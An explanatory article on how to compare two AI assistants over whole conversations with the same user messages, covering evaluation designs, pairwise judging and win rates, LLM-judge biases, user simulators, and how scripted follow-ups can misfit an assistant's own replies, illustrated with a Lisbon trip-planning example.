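# Comparing whole conversations: how to judge which assistant did better when the user's messages are the same

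## What is being compared

Comparing whole conversations is a way to evaluate AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models (LLMs). Two assistants receive the same user messages in the same order, and each writes its own replies. A judge, who may be a person or another language model, then reads both conversations and decides which assistant did better. Developers use these judgments to choose between versions of a product and to rank competing systems.

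Single questions are easier to ask, but they miss much of how a model performs over a conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same tasks both in a single message and in pieces over several turns. The models' ranking on the single-message tasks did not predict which of them would keep performing well when the task came in pieces. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) put nine models through conversations with a simulated user. All nine passed at least 87% of the cases that required keeping track of changing facts. In cases where the user's requests had gradually become infeasible and the right reply was to stop and say so, the average pass rate was about 25%.

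### Notation

A conversation is a sequence of user messages and replies, which Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, write as

C = (u_1, a_1, …, u_T, a_T).

Here u_t is the user's message at turn t, a_t is the assistant's reply to it, and T is the number of turns. The history h_t is everything in the conversation before a_t, including u_t.

Now take two assistants, A and B, and fixed user turns: the evaluator settles the user's messages in advance and sends them unchanged, whatever the assistants reply. The two conversations are

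C^A = (u_1, a_1^A, u_2, a_2^A, …, u_T, a_T^A)

C^B = (u_1, a_1^B, u_2, a_2^B, …, u_T, a_T^B).

The two conversations share every user message u and, barring coincidence, differ in every assistant reply a. At the first turn, both histories consist of u_1 alone. At the second, A continues from (u_1, a_1^A, u_2) and B from (u_1, a_1^B, u_2), and by turn t the histories differ in t − 1 places. So the assistants respond to the same input only at the first turn. After that, each responds to the same user message in a different context, part of which it wrote itself.

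That context can change the outcome. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its last reply again. The average effect was small, a gain of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 2,973 conversations. They then blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one earlier reply was doing harm: without it, the final score rose. (They picked the 237 because the model had done worse than on the complete task, so the figure says nothing about conversations in general.)

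### Four designs

Evaluators compare assistants over several turns in at least four ways, which differ in how much the two sides have in common.

| Design | Constant | Varies | What the judge decides on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replies to one shared history | All user messages and all earlier replies | Only the reply under judgement | One reply |
| Replies turn by turn, own histories | The user messages | The reply under judgement and the assistant's own earlier replies | One reply, T times over |
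| Whole conversations, fixed user turns | The user messages | All T replies | The conversation |
| Whole conversations, reactive user | The user's goal, and usually the opening message | All replies, the later user messages, often the length | The conversation |

A shared history gives the cleanest comparison, because the judge's preference must come from the one reply that differs. It is also convenient for training. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes how methods built for single replies handle long chats by treating everything before the last reply as one prompt and varying only that reply. But often neither A nor B wrote the shared history. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how such a history affects scores in role-play, where a chatbot speaks as a fictional character. They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns, kept the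 user's messages, and rewrote the character's past lines into a better and a worse version. Four chatbots then continued from each. Compared with the original lines, the better ones raised the chatbots' average by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered it by about 0.13. If the shift is the same for both assistants, the winner doesn't change, but neither score describes a conversation that the assistant would have produced itself.

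In a hybrid method, the shared history grows as the chat goes on. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had paid volunteers chat with two models at once. After each message, the volunteer picked the better of two replies, and the chat continued from that one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same convention for collecting training data. An assistant that loses the early turns therefore has to continue a conversation that contains its rival's early replies instead of its own.

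This cannot happen when each assistant has its own history. The two middle rows of the table use the same pair of conversations and differ only in when the judge gives a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn tests. MT-Bench produces pairs of this kind because its follow-up questions exist before any assistant has answered.

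A reactive user, whose next message depends on the assistant's last reply, is closest to ordinary use, but makes the comparison less controlled. If assistant B's user happens to ask an easier follow-up than assistant A's, the judge sees a smoother conversation and may credit B for it.

The choice of design can change the scores. Chen and colleagues ran the same 200 cases in different ways. Models passed 32.5% of the cases when they wrote only the last reply to a ready-made history, 36.5% when a simulated user reacted to their replies, and 43.5% when fixed templates supplied the user's information.

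### Pairs, win rates, judges and simulated users

An evaluator can score each conversation separately or compare two directly. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute scoring as giving a number to a single response to a prompt, and pairwise comparison as stating a preference between two responses, sometimes with the option of a tie. People are not good at absolute scoring. One person's 7 is another's 5, and *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), which introduces a method where people compare two whole chats side by side, reports that the first system an annotator sees affects their scores for the rest. Having one person look at both conversations removes much of this inconsistency. Pairwise comparison helps language models too. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five LLMs judged 403 pairs of replies in which one reply was correct by construction and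 the other contained a planted error. When asked which was better, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in only 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% were ties.

But the direct choice also put the wrong reply ahead in 11% of pairs, compared with about 1% for separate scores. Pairing forces the judge to decide, and some of those decisions are bad. Tripathi and colleagues took replies that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without making them better. The pairwise preference flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLMs gave paired answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a ten-point scale, differences that chance could explain. When forced to choose, the same LLMs still picked winners, but often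 picked differently on a second try. Pairing therefore makes a judge more sensitive to both real and irrelevant differences. That seems a worthwhile trade-off when comparing only two assistants, provided the judge may call a tie.

One verdict says little, so evaluators repeat the comparison over many sets of user messages and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that an assistant wins. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the quantity behind it. Let P(x ≻ x′) be the probability that a judge prefers conversation x to conversation x′. The preference for A over B is the average of that probability over the conversations that A and B would produce, and a win rate is an estimate of this average. The estimate depends on what happens to ties. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for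 Interactive Agents*, count a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons.

Others leave ties out. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 383 comparisons of two speech systems on how well they time small listening noises such as "mm-hm". The new system won 261, lost 54 and tied 68. Its win rate without the ties is 82.9%, the figure in the paper. The same verdicts give 77.0% if a tie counts as half a win and 68.1% if it counts as no win. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better an assistant is. An assistant that is slightly better in every comparison gets 100%, the same as one that is far better in every comparison.

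An LLM judge is a language model that is given both conversations in a prompt and asked which assistant did better. The instruction can be very short. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), the model must answer "A", "B" or, for a tie, "Fair". LLM judges are fast and cheap, but they have biases. The best known is position bias, a tendency to favour a conversation because of where it appears in the prompt. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that different LLM judges agree far more about which systems are good when they choose between two answers than when they give scores, but that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. To correct for position bias, Zheng and colleagues ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same conversation is chosen both times.

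A user simulator is a language model that plays the user. It works from a description of the person, including a goal, some facts and perhaps a temperament, and writes each message after reading the assistant's last reply. In Chen and colleagues' simulator, one model call identifies what the assistant asked for or got wrong, fixed rules determine the user's next move, and another call puts that move into words. Lee and colleagues' simulator tracks which concepts the user has grasped, so that a novice and an expert ask different follow-ups. Researchers use simulators because recruiting real people for every test is expensive and hard to repeat. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulated users were so cooperative that assistants succeeded more often with them than with the people.

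### Three days in Lisbon

Take a small invented case with fixed user turns and T = 4.

The user opens with "Plan three days in Lisbon for me. I'm vegetarian." Assistant A proposes the Alfama district on day one, the National Tile Museum on day two and Belém on day three, and names a vegetarian restaurant for each evening. Assistant B proposes the old centre on day one, the beach at Cascais on day two and the Gulbenkian Museum on day three, with a vegetarian lunch each day.

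The next message is "Swap the museum on day two for something outdoors." A replies, "Done. Day two is now a walk in Monsanto forest park." B's plan has no museum on day two, so B replies, "Day two is already outdoors. Did you mean the Gulbenkian on day three? I could put a walk in Monsanto there instead."

Then the user asks, "What will that cost?" A answers, "About €210: €120 for food, €30 for transport and €60 for tickets." B answers, "About €180 with the Gulbenkian, or €165 with the walk."

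The last message is "Put it all in one table." A produces an attractive table with a row for each day, columns for morning, afternoon and dinner, and a total of €210. Dinner on day three is grilled sardines. B's table is plainer and lists the place, lunch and cost for each day. It still includes the Gulbenkian, every lunch is vegetarian, and the total is €180.

The user's second message fits A's plan but makes no sense as a reply to B's. B sensibly asks about it, but the user's next scripted message is about the cost and doesn't answer B's question. A judge has to decide whether the resulting confusion counts against B or against whoever wrote the messages.

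A's table includes sardines, but a rater who sees only the last exchange will probably prefer it, because the word "vegetarian" appears three turns earlier. B's question is also hard to judge at the point where B asks it, and in this example the user never responds. Shani and colleagues argue that a rater must see how the user responds, and what the assistant does with the response, to tell whether asking for details was better than answering directly.

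Even after deciding who won each turn, a judge still has to combine those results into a verdict on the whole conversation. Suppose A does better on the opening plan, the swap and the cost, and B does better on the table. Smith and colleagues, who hold that a conversation is more than the sum of its parts, tried both averaging over turns and awarding the conversation to whichever assistant won the most turns. A wins under either rule, by three turns to one, although the table is the part the user will take to Lisbon.

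## What fixed user messages do to the comparison

In the Lisbon example, the user asked to swap the museum on day two, but assistant B's plan had no museum that day. This is a misfit, a user message that does not suit the reply it follows. Nobody talking to B would have sent that message, but B received it because whoever wrote the script had a plan like A's in mind.

### Kinds of misfit

The museum request refers to something only A said. A can do as the user asks, but B has to notice that the request doesn't match its plan, work out what the user might mean and explain the problem. A isn't tested on those skills, and the judge may not notice that B had the harder task.

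A message can also ask for something the assistant has already given. Suppose B had put prices in its first plan, and two turns later the user asked, "What will that cost?" B would look wordy if it repeated the figures and curt if it only pointed back to them. A left the prices out, so the question fits its conversation and the answer is new. A judge who compares only these two replies will probably prefer A's, although B gave the user the information sooner.

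Fixed user messages probably distort the comparison most when they don't answer an assistant's clarifying question. B asks whether the user means the Gulbenkian on day three, but the next message is about the cost. B still doesn't know which plan to price, so it gives two totals, and its final table contains a museum that the user may have wanted to drop. If B had guessed and replaced the Gulbenkian without asking, its conversation would have one total, one table and no unanswered question. Even a bad guess would do B little harm, because the script contains no complaint about it. A developer who chooses between versions of an assistant this way will tend to choose the one that guesses.

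When the user can respond to each reply, asking for clarification can lead to a different conversation than answering immediately. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that decide which model should answer each message, therefore has two tracks. One uses recorded conversations, and in the other a simulated user reads each reply before writing again.

Fixed user messages can omit a correction that an assistant needs or include one that it doesn't. If A had put the sardines in its first plan, a vegetarian would have objected at turn 2, but the script has no objection, so A would continue uncorrected. Real users often object. *PersonaForge* (2026) searched records of people working with AI agents for phrases that signal an error and found them in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. When an evaluator replays such a session, a line like "No, I said vegetarian" makes no sense after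 a reply from an assistant that remembered, but cutting the line spares an assistant that forgot from being corrected.

### Misfit and carry-over

An assistant's earlier replies also shape its later ones, an effect called carry-over. Although the user's messages were the same, A's final table has a column for dinner because its first plan named a restaurant for each evening, while B's table lists lunches because its earlier plan did.

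Carry-over also happens with live users. An assistant that creates confusion at turn 2 and still can't resolve it by turn 4 is a worse assistant. A comparison of whole conversations should count that, but it should not count misfit, which is a defect of the script. The judge sees both as differences between later replies, though, and the two can combine. For example, B's unanswered question about the Gulbenkian stays in its history and complicates the next two turns.

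### Questions written for somebody else's answers

Researchers ran into this problem some years ago in conversational question answering, where a system answers a series of questions about a passage of text. The test data came from pairs of people, one asking questions and the other answering from the passage. Evaluators gave a system the recorded questions in order and showed it the human's earlier answers, known as the gold history, in place of its own. Every question then fitted the conversation before it, but the system never had to continue from its own mistakes.

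In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) examined what happens when the system's own answers go into the history instead. They read 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four systems they tested, and found that 23% of the recorded questions had become invalid.

In 44.0% of the invalid questions, a pronoun or phrase no longer referred to anything. In one recorded conversation, a person asked for a band's first song, learned its title and then asked, "How did it fare?" The system had failed to name a song, so "it" meant nothing. Another 39.1% were incoherent, such as a question about a mumps diagnosis that the system had never mentioned. The remaining 16.9% are hard to catch because the question sounds fine, but its correct answer had changed. For example, "this change in crew" meant one musician's return in the recorded conversation and another's departure in the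 system's.

The Lisbon script contains a mild case of this. "What will that cost?" fits both conversations but refers to a different plan in each, so a scoring guide that expects €210 would mark B wrong even though B added correctly. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of voice assistants, avoids recorded follow-ups for this reason. It gives every model the same history and scores only the last reply.

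Misfit can follow a correct answer as well as a wrong one. Of the lost references, 39.8% followed a wrong answer, while 37.0% followed an answer to an open question that was correct but differed from the one the person had given. Two modern assistants asked to plan a holiday can differ far more than systems that copy a phrase out of a passage, so misfit could easily be more common with them.

Li, Gao and colleagues also had people hold 1,446 conversations with the four systems, asking questions and judging the answers. These judgments can show which automatic method ranks the systems in the same order as people do. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the recorded one.

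| | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold history (F1) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| Own history (F1) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Own history, lost references rewritten (F1) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| People ask and judge (% correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

GraphFlow beats BERT when tested with gold histories but loses to it in conversations with people. Testing the four systems with their own histories ranks them in the same order as the conversations with people, even when misfit questions are included. BERT's lead over GraphFlow in those conversations is only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The questions that the passage could answer provide stronger evidence, because gold histories put GraphFlow first on them, while people and own histories both put it third.

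For the rewritten row, Li, Gao and colleagues used a program to find lost references and put the missing names back into the questions. They conclude that this brings automatic scores closer to human judgement, but surprisingly, it left the ranking unchanged and recovered only 0.7 of the 6.5 points that ExCorD lost without the gold history. So lost references that a program can repair explain little of the drop. Part of the rest may come from losing other help that the gold history gave. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of assistants that call software functions, warns that models can pick up the style of a correct history, and even the order in which to call functions, which inflates their scores at later turns.

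### What the comparison measures

Let S(X, u) be the average score a judge gives to the conversation when assistant X receives the user messages u. A comparison with fixed user turns measures

D_fixed = S(A, u) − S(B, u).

This is the effect of changing the assistant while the user's messages stay the same. Someone who is choosing an assistant usually wants to know something else, namely how the conversations would differ if the user could react. Write U_A for the messages the user would send when talking to A, and U_B for those the user would send to B. The quantity of interest is then

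D_live = S(A, U_A) − S(B, U_B).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

D_live − D_fixed = [S(A, U_A) − S(A, u)] − [S(B, U_B) − S(B, u)].

The first bracket is what A gains from a user who reacts to it, and the second is what B gains. If the gains are equal, the scripted comparison gives the right difference, even if the script's messages are clumsy. If they are unequal, it can produce the wrong winner. For example, suppose A scores 7 and B scores 5 with the script, but A scores 7.5 and B scores 8 with reactive users. The script puts A ahead by 2 points when B is better by half a point with users who react. An assistant that asks good questions has the most to gain from a user who answers them, so the error is biased against assistants of that style.

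D_fixed is still useful. A developer who wants to know whether a new version still remembers facts from ten turns ago should keep the user's messages fixed. But the result leaves out every effect that depends on how the user reacts. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, by Li and colleagues, also relies on replay and notes that its estimates hold for the recorded messages, and that a real user might have written different ones after different replies.

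Statistical methods for correcting this kind of mismatch don't work for language models. They take a log of old conversations and give more weight to those in which the old assistant happened to reply as the new one would. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which studies what happens when an AI agent switches models partway through a task, explains that a reply can be any text, so the log almost certainly doesn't contain the replies a new model would write, which leaves no suitable conversations to give more weight to.

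### Whose messages are they?

The value of D_fixed depends on u, which often comes from a recorded conversation with another assistant.

The average results in TurnFlow suggest that using recorded user messages hardly matters. On its 200 matched cases, Chen and colleagues found a pass rate of 35.0% with recorded messages and 36.5% with a simulated user, a difference of three cases. Templates gave a higher pass rate, 43.5%, but they don't take this as a sign of better simulation. The templates made the test easier because they state each fact in full and on schedule, whereas the simulated user sometimes leaves facts out or rephrases them.

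But averages can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. To check for this, Chen and colleagues found scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. They then gave one model the user messages recorded with the other. User messages from passing conversations turned 45.8% of the failures into passes, and those from failing conversations turned 54.2% of the passes into failures. Adding the other model's replies raised these figures to 62.5% and 60.4%. In a control, models received user messages from their own earlier conversations, and only 3.6% of verdicts changed.

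Chen and colleagues conclude that recorded messages carry the history of the model that elicited them. Their numbers are striking, but every pair was in the test because its two results differed. With only two possible verdicts, any change is a change toward the other model's result. Pairs of coin flips selected in the same way would show a 50% "transfer" in each direction when flipped again.

The control rules out the simplest version of that worry, that verdicts change whenever a model writes its replies afresh. When a model received its own messages again, the verdicts almost never changed. The judge is also an unlikely cause, since Chen and colleagues had already removed scenarios on which its verdict varied over 15 repeated readings of the same reply. Unfamiliar messages were not simply making the task harder either, since the verdicts changed in both directions.

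Two doubts remain. First, scenarios that split the models are likely to be borderline ones, where verdicts change easily, and the paper doesn't state that the control used such scenarios. Second, the control seems to replay the messages that led to the original verdict, so it can't show what would happen if the same model had a second conversation with the simulated user and got new messages. On a borderline scenario, any new set of messages might change the verdict about half the time, and 45.8% and 54.2% are both close to half. A better control would use the user's messages from a conversation with a third model that had the same result as the model under test. If the verdict changed just as often, the experiment would have shown that models are sensitive to the user's wording, a weaker claim than that one model's success or failure carries over to another.

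Either reading is a problem for a comparison that takes its user messages from a conversation with one of the two assistants. The result depends on the cases where one assistant passes and the other fails, and these are the cases in which the borrowed messages changed so many verdicts. Suppose A passes and B fails in 20 cases, and the reverse happens in 12. If B is then given the messages recorded with A, the rates above imply that B passes about 9 of the 20 and fails 6 or 7 of the 12. If the cases on which they agreed stay the same, A's lead of 20 to 12 becomes roughly 11 to 5. About half of the original disagreements become ties, so the two assistants look more alike than they are.

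An evaluator without a neutral script can at least run the comparison twice, first with user messages recorded in a conversation with A, then with those from a conversation with B. If the winner changes, the choice of script determined the result.

### How much earlier replies matter

The "Acknowledged" experiment in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* comes close to isolating carry-over. Most of its user messages just supply the next piece of a task, so they still make sense when the earlier replies are blank.

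Blanking the earlier replies raised scores by only 0.027 on average (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041) because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. Among conversations with a pass/fail score, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped on tasks that call software functions (+0.223) and hurt on programming tasks (−0.133), where one would expect earlier drafts to be useful. Four of the five models did better without their earlier replies, but DeepSeek V3.2 did worse, by 0.149. So carry-over can change the gap between two assistants as well as their scores.

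Blanked replies are also shorter, so models might do better only because they have less to read. Li and colleagues tested this on 264 conversations by repeating the word "Acknowledged" until each blank was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with long blanks and 0.069 with short ones. The effect must therefore come from something in the content of the replies, not their length.

The one-turn edits gave more dramatic results but are weaker evidence. The researchers blanked a single reply, then let the model write all its later replies again. On average, this improved the final score at 31.5% of the positions they tried in a conversation, made no difference at 57.6% and lowered it at 10.8%. Of the 157 conversations with a pass/fail score, 76 went from failure to success with at least one of the edits.

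Where the score was pass or fail, though, all the selected conversations had failed, so an edit could only help or do nothing. Each conversation also got about six attempts, and one lucky attempt was enough to count as a rescue. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 fell into the same class (better, worse or no change) in all three runs. Some of the rescues are surely luck, but the experiment still shows that a single early reply can make a conversation fail.

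A shared history removes these differences, and the effect on scores depends on the task. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Hy-MultiTurn*, using long scripted conversations in Chinese. They tested 17 model configurations with three kinds of history: the model's own replies, replies written by GPT-5.5, and user messages with no replies. The scores below are percentages of the weighted requirements met.

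| Task | Own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember a fact mentioned in passing | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Combine facts that the user keeps revising | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Hold back until a condition is met | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

In the first task, a user might complain about cat hair on the couch and, some forty turns later, ask for flowers for the living room. Lilies can kill cats, so the earlier remark matters. Ye and colleagues think GPT-5.5's replies help because they turn a passing remark into an explicit condition that later replies can use. The benefit disappears when the replies are removed. In the second task, GPT-5.5's replies are no better than none, so the harm comes from the model's own summaries, which keep prices and dates that the user has since changed. In the third task, models act too soon whatever they have read, so the history makes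 almost no difference.

These averages come from one run with one judge, so small differences between models mean little, but some differences are large. On the memory task, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite beat DeepSeek V4 Flash by 21 points when each continued from its own replies (34.9 to 13.8), but DeepSeek led by about 6 when the history contained GPT-5.5's replies. Gemini's lead with own histories was not due to chance, since it was also well ahead in the benchmark's main results, which average three runs and three judges. On the task with revised facts, all but one of the configurations scored between 43 and 88 with their own replies, but between 65 and 88 with GPT-5.5's. A good shared history helps the weaker models, so their scores don't show how well they would have done with their own replies.

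Some evidence points the other way. *TurnWise* (2026) replaced the replies in its shared histories with ones from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the ranking of models stayed the same. One model scored 10.0 before the change and 9.4 after it, while a version with extra training on conversations scored 20.7 and 20.4. But the second model scored about twice as high as the first, so changing the histories would have needed a large effect to reverse their order. The test therefore gives little evidence about assistants that are close, which is when people most need a careful comparison.

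For judging whole conversations, it is better to have each assistant continue from its own earlier replies than from a shared history. The fixed user messages can fail to fit those replies, but a shared history leaves out how each assistant handled the earlier turns, which the verdict is supposed to include.

### Writing and checking a script

Test writers can avoid much of this misfit by basing follow-ups on what the user knows or wants rather than on what the assistant said. "Rewrite your previous response in half the length" and "I forgot to mention that we're bringing a toddler" fit any reasonable reply. "Swap the museum on day two for something outdoors" fits only a plan with a museum on day two, but "Make day two an outdoor day" asks for nearly the same thing and fits both Lisbon plans. Any test with prewritten follow-ups, including MT-Bench, depends on messages that fit any reasonable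 reply.

Feedback can also be generic enough to suit any wrong answer. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) answers every failed attempt at a problem with the same sentence, which tells the model that it was wrong and should try another way. The script is not completely fixed, however, because a right answer ends the conversation, so a better model receives fewer messages.

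In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) plan the user's messages backwards from a problem with a known answer. By the last message, the user has asked for exactly that problem. Before then, the user may reveal facts one at a time, give a wrong figure and later correct it, or begin with a related task. The corrections concern the user's own mistakes, so they make sense whatever the assistant has said. To check that an invented earlier task doesn't alter the final problem, the researchers have a reference model solve that problem with and without the added facts. They discard the earlier task if the answer changes and no longer matches the known one.

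Scripts like these can still reveal differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 scored 76% and 75% on database queries when the whole request came in one message, but 53% and 68% after seven scripted turns. It helps that only the final answer is scored, because a judge who reads the whole conversation also sees the middle, where an assistant may have asked for a fact that the script was going to reveal two turns later.

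A simple check before the run is to read the user's messages alone. Any message that makes sense only after a particular reply needs rewriting. This catches the museum example, but not a question that one assistant has already answered or a clarifying question that the script leaves unanswered, because those depend on what the assistants write. After the run, someone therefore has to read both conversations and check at each turn whether the user's message refers to something that isn't there, requests something already given, or leaves a question unanswered.

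Software can do part of this. The program in *Ditch the Gold Standard* works out what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to, once with the recorded history and once with the system's own, and flags the question if the results differ. In a check by hand, its precision and recall were both 72%. If 23 of 100 messages were misfits, it would flag about 23 messages, 6 or 7 of them fine, and miss 6 or 7 real misfits. That is accurate enough for choosing which messages a person should check first, but not for cleaning a test set without human review.

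It also helps to know how much results vary when nothing has changed. *The Replay Gap* measures this by running the same model twice from the same point. When two assistants are being compared, the equivalent is to send each one the same script again and count how many verdicts change.

Discarding every conversation with a misfit creates a new bias. If B asks more questions than A, the discarded conversations will mostly be those in which B asked, and the comparison will cover only cases where B behaved like A. It is better to rewrite the faulty message and run both assistants again. If the misfit is an ignored question, rewriting the message in advance won't work, and the evaluator needs a live or simulated user who can answer it. If neither is practical, the evaluator should report the number of misfits for each assistant alongside the result. For example, if B loses 30 conversations and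 the user's messages misfit only B's replies in 20 of them, the win rate reflects the script at least as much as it reflects B.

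## Letting the user react

The user's messages will fit the replies if the user reads each reply before writing the next message. But every way of letting the user react makes the assistants somewhat harder to compare, because they may receive different messages, or one may receive messages written in response to the other's replies.

### A separate person for each assistant

The simplest design gives each assistant its own user. One person works on a task with A, such as planning three days in Lisbon, and rates the conversation when they finish. Another person does the same with B. Each user message fits the reply before it, and the user answers B's question about the Gulbenkian.

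Letting the user react makes the rating depend on who the user is. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine assistants, some about maths problems and some about writing a document. The workers chose their own problems and were assigned an assistant at random, and in maths there were 34 pairs in which two people took the same problem to the same assistant. In 55.9% of those pairs, the two ratings differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale. Some of that is people using the scale differently, but in 12 of the 34 pairs one person reached the right answer and the other didn't.

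Some differences between users are systematic. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people do customer-service tasks with an assistant built on GPT-4o. It succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. If A happened to get more Standard American English speakers than B, A would look better than it is.

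Assigning people to assistants at random prevents systematic bias but doesn't remove noise. If both assistants succeed about half the time, 200 conversations with each give a standard error of 5 percentage points on the difference, so even a 9-point lead could be chance. Those 400 conversations would cost over $2,000 at the $5.33 to $6.50 per conversation that Dou and colleagues report.

The same person could talk to both assistants in turn. That removes the difference between people, but someone who has just solved a problem with A no longer needs B's help. Swapping the order for half the participants balances the effect of going first on average, though the second conversation still differs from a first one.

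### One person writing to both

On Chatbot Arena, the public website that Zheng and colleagues describe alongside MT-Bench, one person sends each message to two anonymous models at once and sees their answers side by side. Each model continues from its own replies. After one or more turns, the person votes for a model or calls a tie, and only then sees the models' names.

Both assistants now face the same person with the same task and tastes, but even a live person can't write one message that replies to two different things. If the person answers B's question with "Yes, the Gulbenkian", A receives the same words although it never mentioned the Gulbenkian, so the message again doesn't fit A's conversation.

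*FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem cascading bias. In its example, a person asks three chatbots for their favourite singer, and only one names Michael Jackson. The person then asks all three why they love Michael Jackson. The other two have to explain a preference they never expressed, which makes their replies worse.

In Chatbot Arena, both assistants receive the same message from the user, so a message that reacts to one assistant's reply may not fit the other's. This favours the assistant the user is reacting to, which is probably the one they have preferred so far. A small early lead can therefore grow even if the leading assistant's later replies are no better. Users can avoid this by writing messages that suit both replies, but then their messages are more or less scripted and no longer react to what each assistant said.

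### Choosing a reply and carrying on

Ma and colleagues address this by giving all the chatbots a shared history. A person talks to several chatbots at once and picks the best reply at every turn. That reply is added to every chatbot's history, so the person's next message fits each one. Smith and colleagues' volunteers did the same with two models.

To test the remedy, Ma and colleagues compared rankings of five chatbots with a standard in which people scored conversations with each chatbot separately. The rankings matched the standard exactly in both English and Chinese when the chatbots shared a history. When each Chinese chatbot had its own history again, the rank correlation fell to 0.6, meaning that two of the ten pairs of chatbots were in the wrong order. Chatbot Arena's design got two pairs wrong in English and one in Chinese, but it also differed in that people compared only two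 chatbots at a time and voted at the end.

The researchers also found that, without the shared history, the chatbot picked first was more likely to win later turns (p = 0.0016). They attribute this to cascading bias, but a chatbot that was simply better would also win both early and late turns. The change in the ranking is more convincing, although it comes from one group of five chatbots. These were also easy to tell apart by today's standards, with the English ones ranging from 90 million to 11 billion parameters.

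A serious drawback of the shared history is that it deletes the loser's mistakes. Suppose A puts sardines in its first plan and the person picks B's vegetarian plan instead. A then continues from B's plan, having lost only one turn, the same penalty as for a slightly dull reply. If A had continued from its own plan, the user would have had to object, and A would have had to repair it.

Good replies can also drop out of the history, so this method is hardly better than a script for judging clarifying questions. If B asks which museum the user means and A just picks one, the person may prefer A's reply because it starts planning right away. B's question then drops out before anyone can answer it, so nobody finds out whether it would have led to a better plan.

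The design also produces a verdict on each turn of a conversation that both assistants helped write, so neither has a whole conversation of its own to judge. Later turns still matter. When Ma and colleagues limited conversations to one or two turns, they could not recover the full ranking, because some chatbots started well and then got worse.

### Comparisons inside an ordinary chat

In the previous designs, people talk to the assistants to test them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) instead collects comparisons from people who are using a chat app for their own purposes. They choose a model and talk to it as usual. Occasionally, the app invites them to compare two replies, and they can decline before seeing either. One reply comes from the model they have been using, which Scale AI calls the in-flow model, and the other from an opponent the app selects. The app hides both models' names.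 They pick the better reply or mark both as good or both as bad. The chat continues from the winning reply, or from the in-flow model's reply after a tie, and the app suggests switching to the winner.

The main benefit is that the requests are real. But the opponent joins a conversation that another model has mostly written, with a user who chose that model and may like its style. Any advantage this gives the chosen model counts against models that few people choose, because they will usually be the opponent.

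Scale AI includes a term for the in-flow model in its ranking formula, which can correct for the average advantage of being the in-flow model. The term can't fully correct for an advantage that grows with the length of the chat or is larger for some models than others. Each comparison also covers only a single reply, so it can't show how the opponent would have handled the conversation from the start.

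### A simulated user

A user simulator gives each assistant its own conversation without needing a new person each time. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses one to test assistants that look things up with software. One simulated user asks when a big game is on, but doesn't mention at first that it means the Lakers in October. If the assistant asks, the simulator supplies the missing facts. After the assistant answers, the simulator writes a follow-up request that builds on the answer. One model call checks each message for eleven kinds of fault, and another rewrites the faulty ones. In a test, these steps rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages and reduced the faults in them by 41.2%, as counted by a separate set of rules.

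The follow-ups depend on the assistant's answers, so A may get an easier one than B by luck. Gholami and colleagues run one conversation for each of 2,620 problems, enough for much of this luck to average out across the test. But it doesn't average out within a single problem, so we can't tell from one pair of conversations which assistant handles that problem better.

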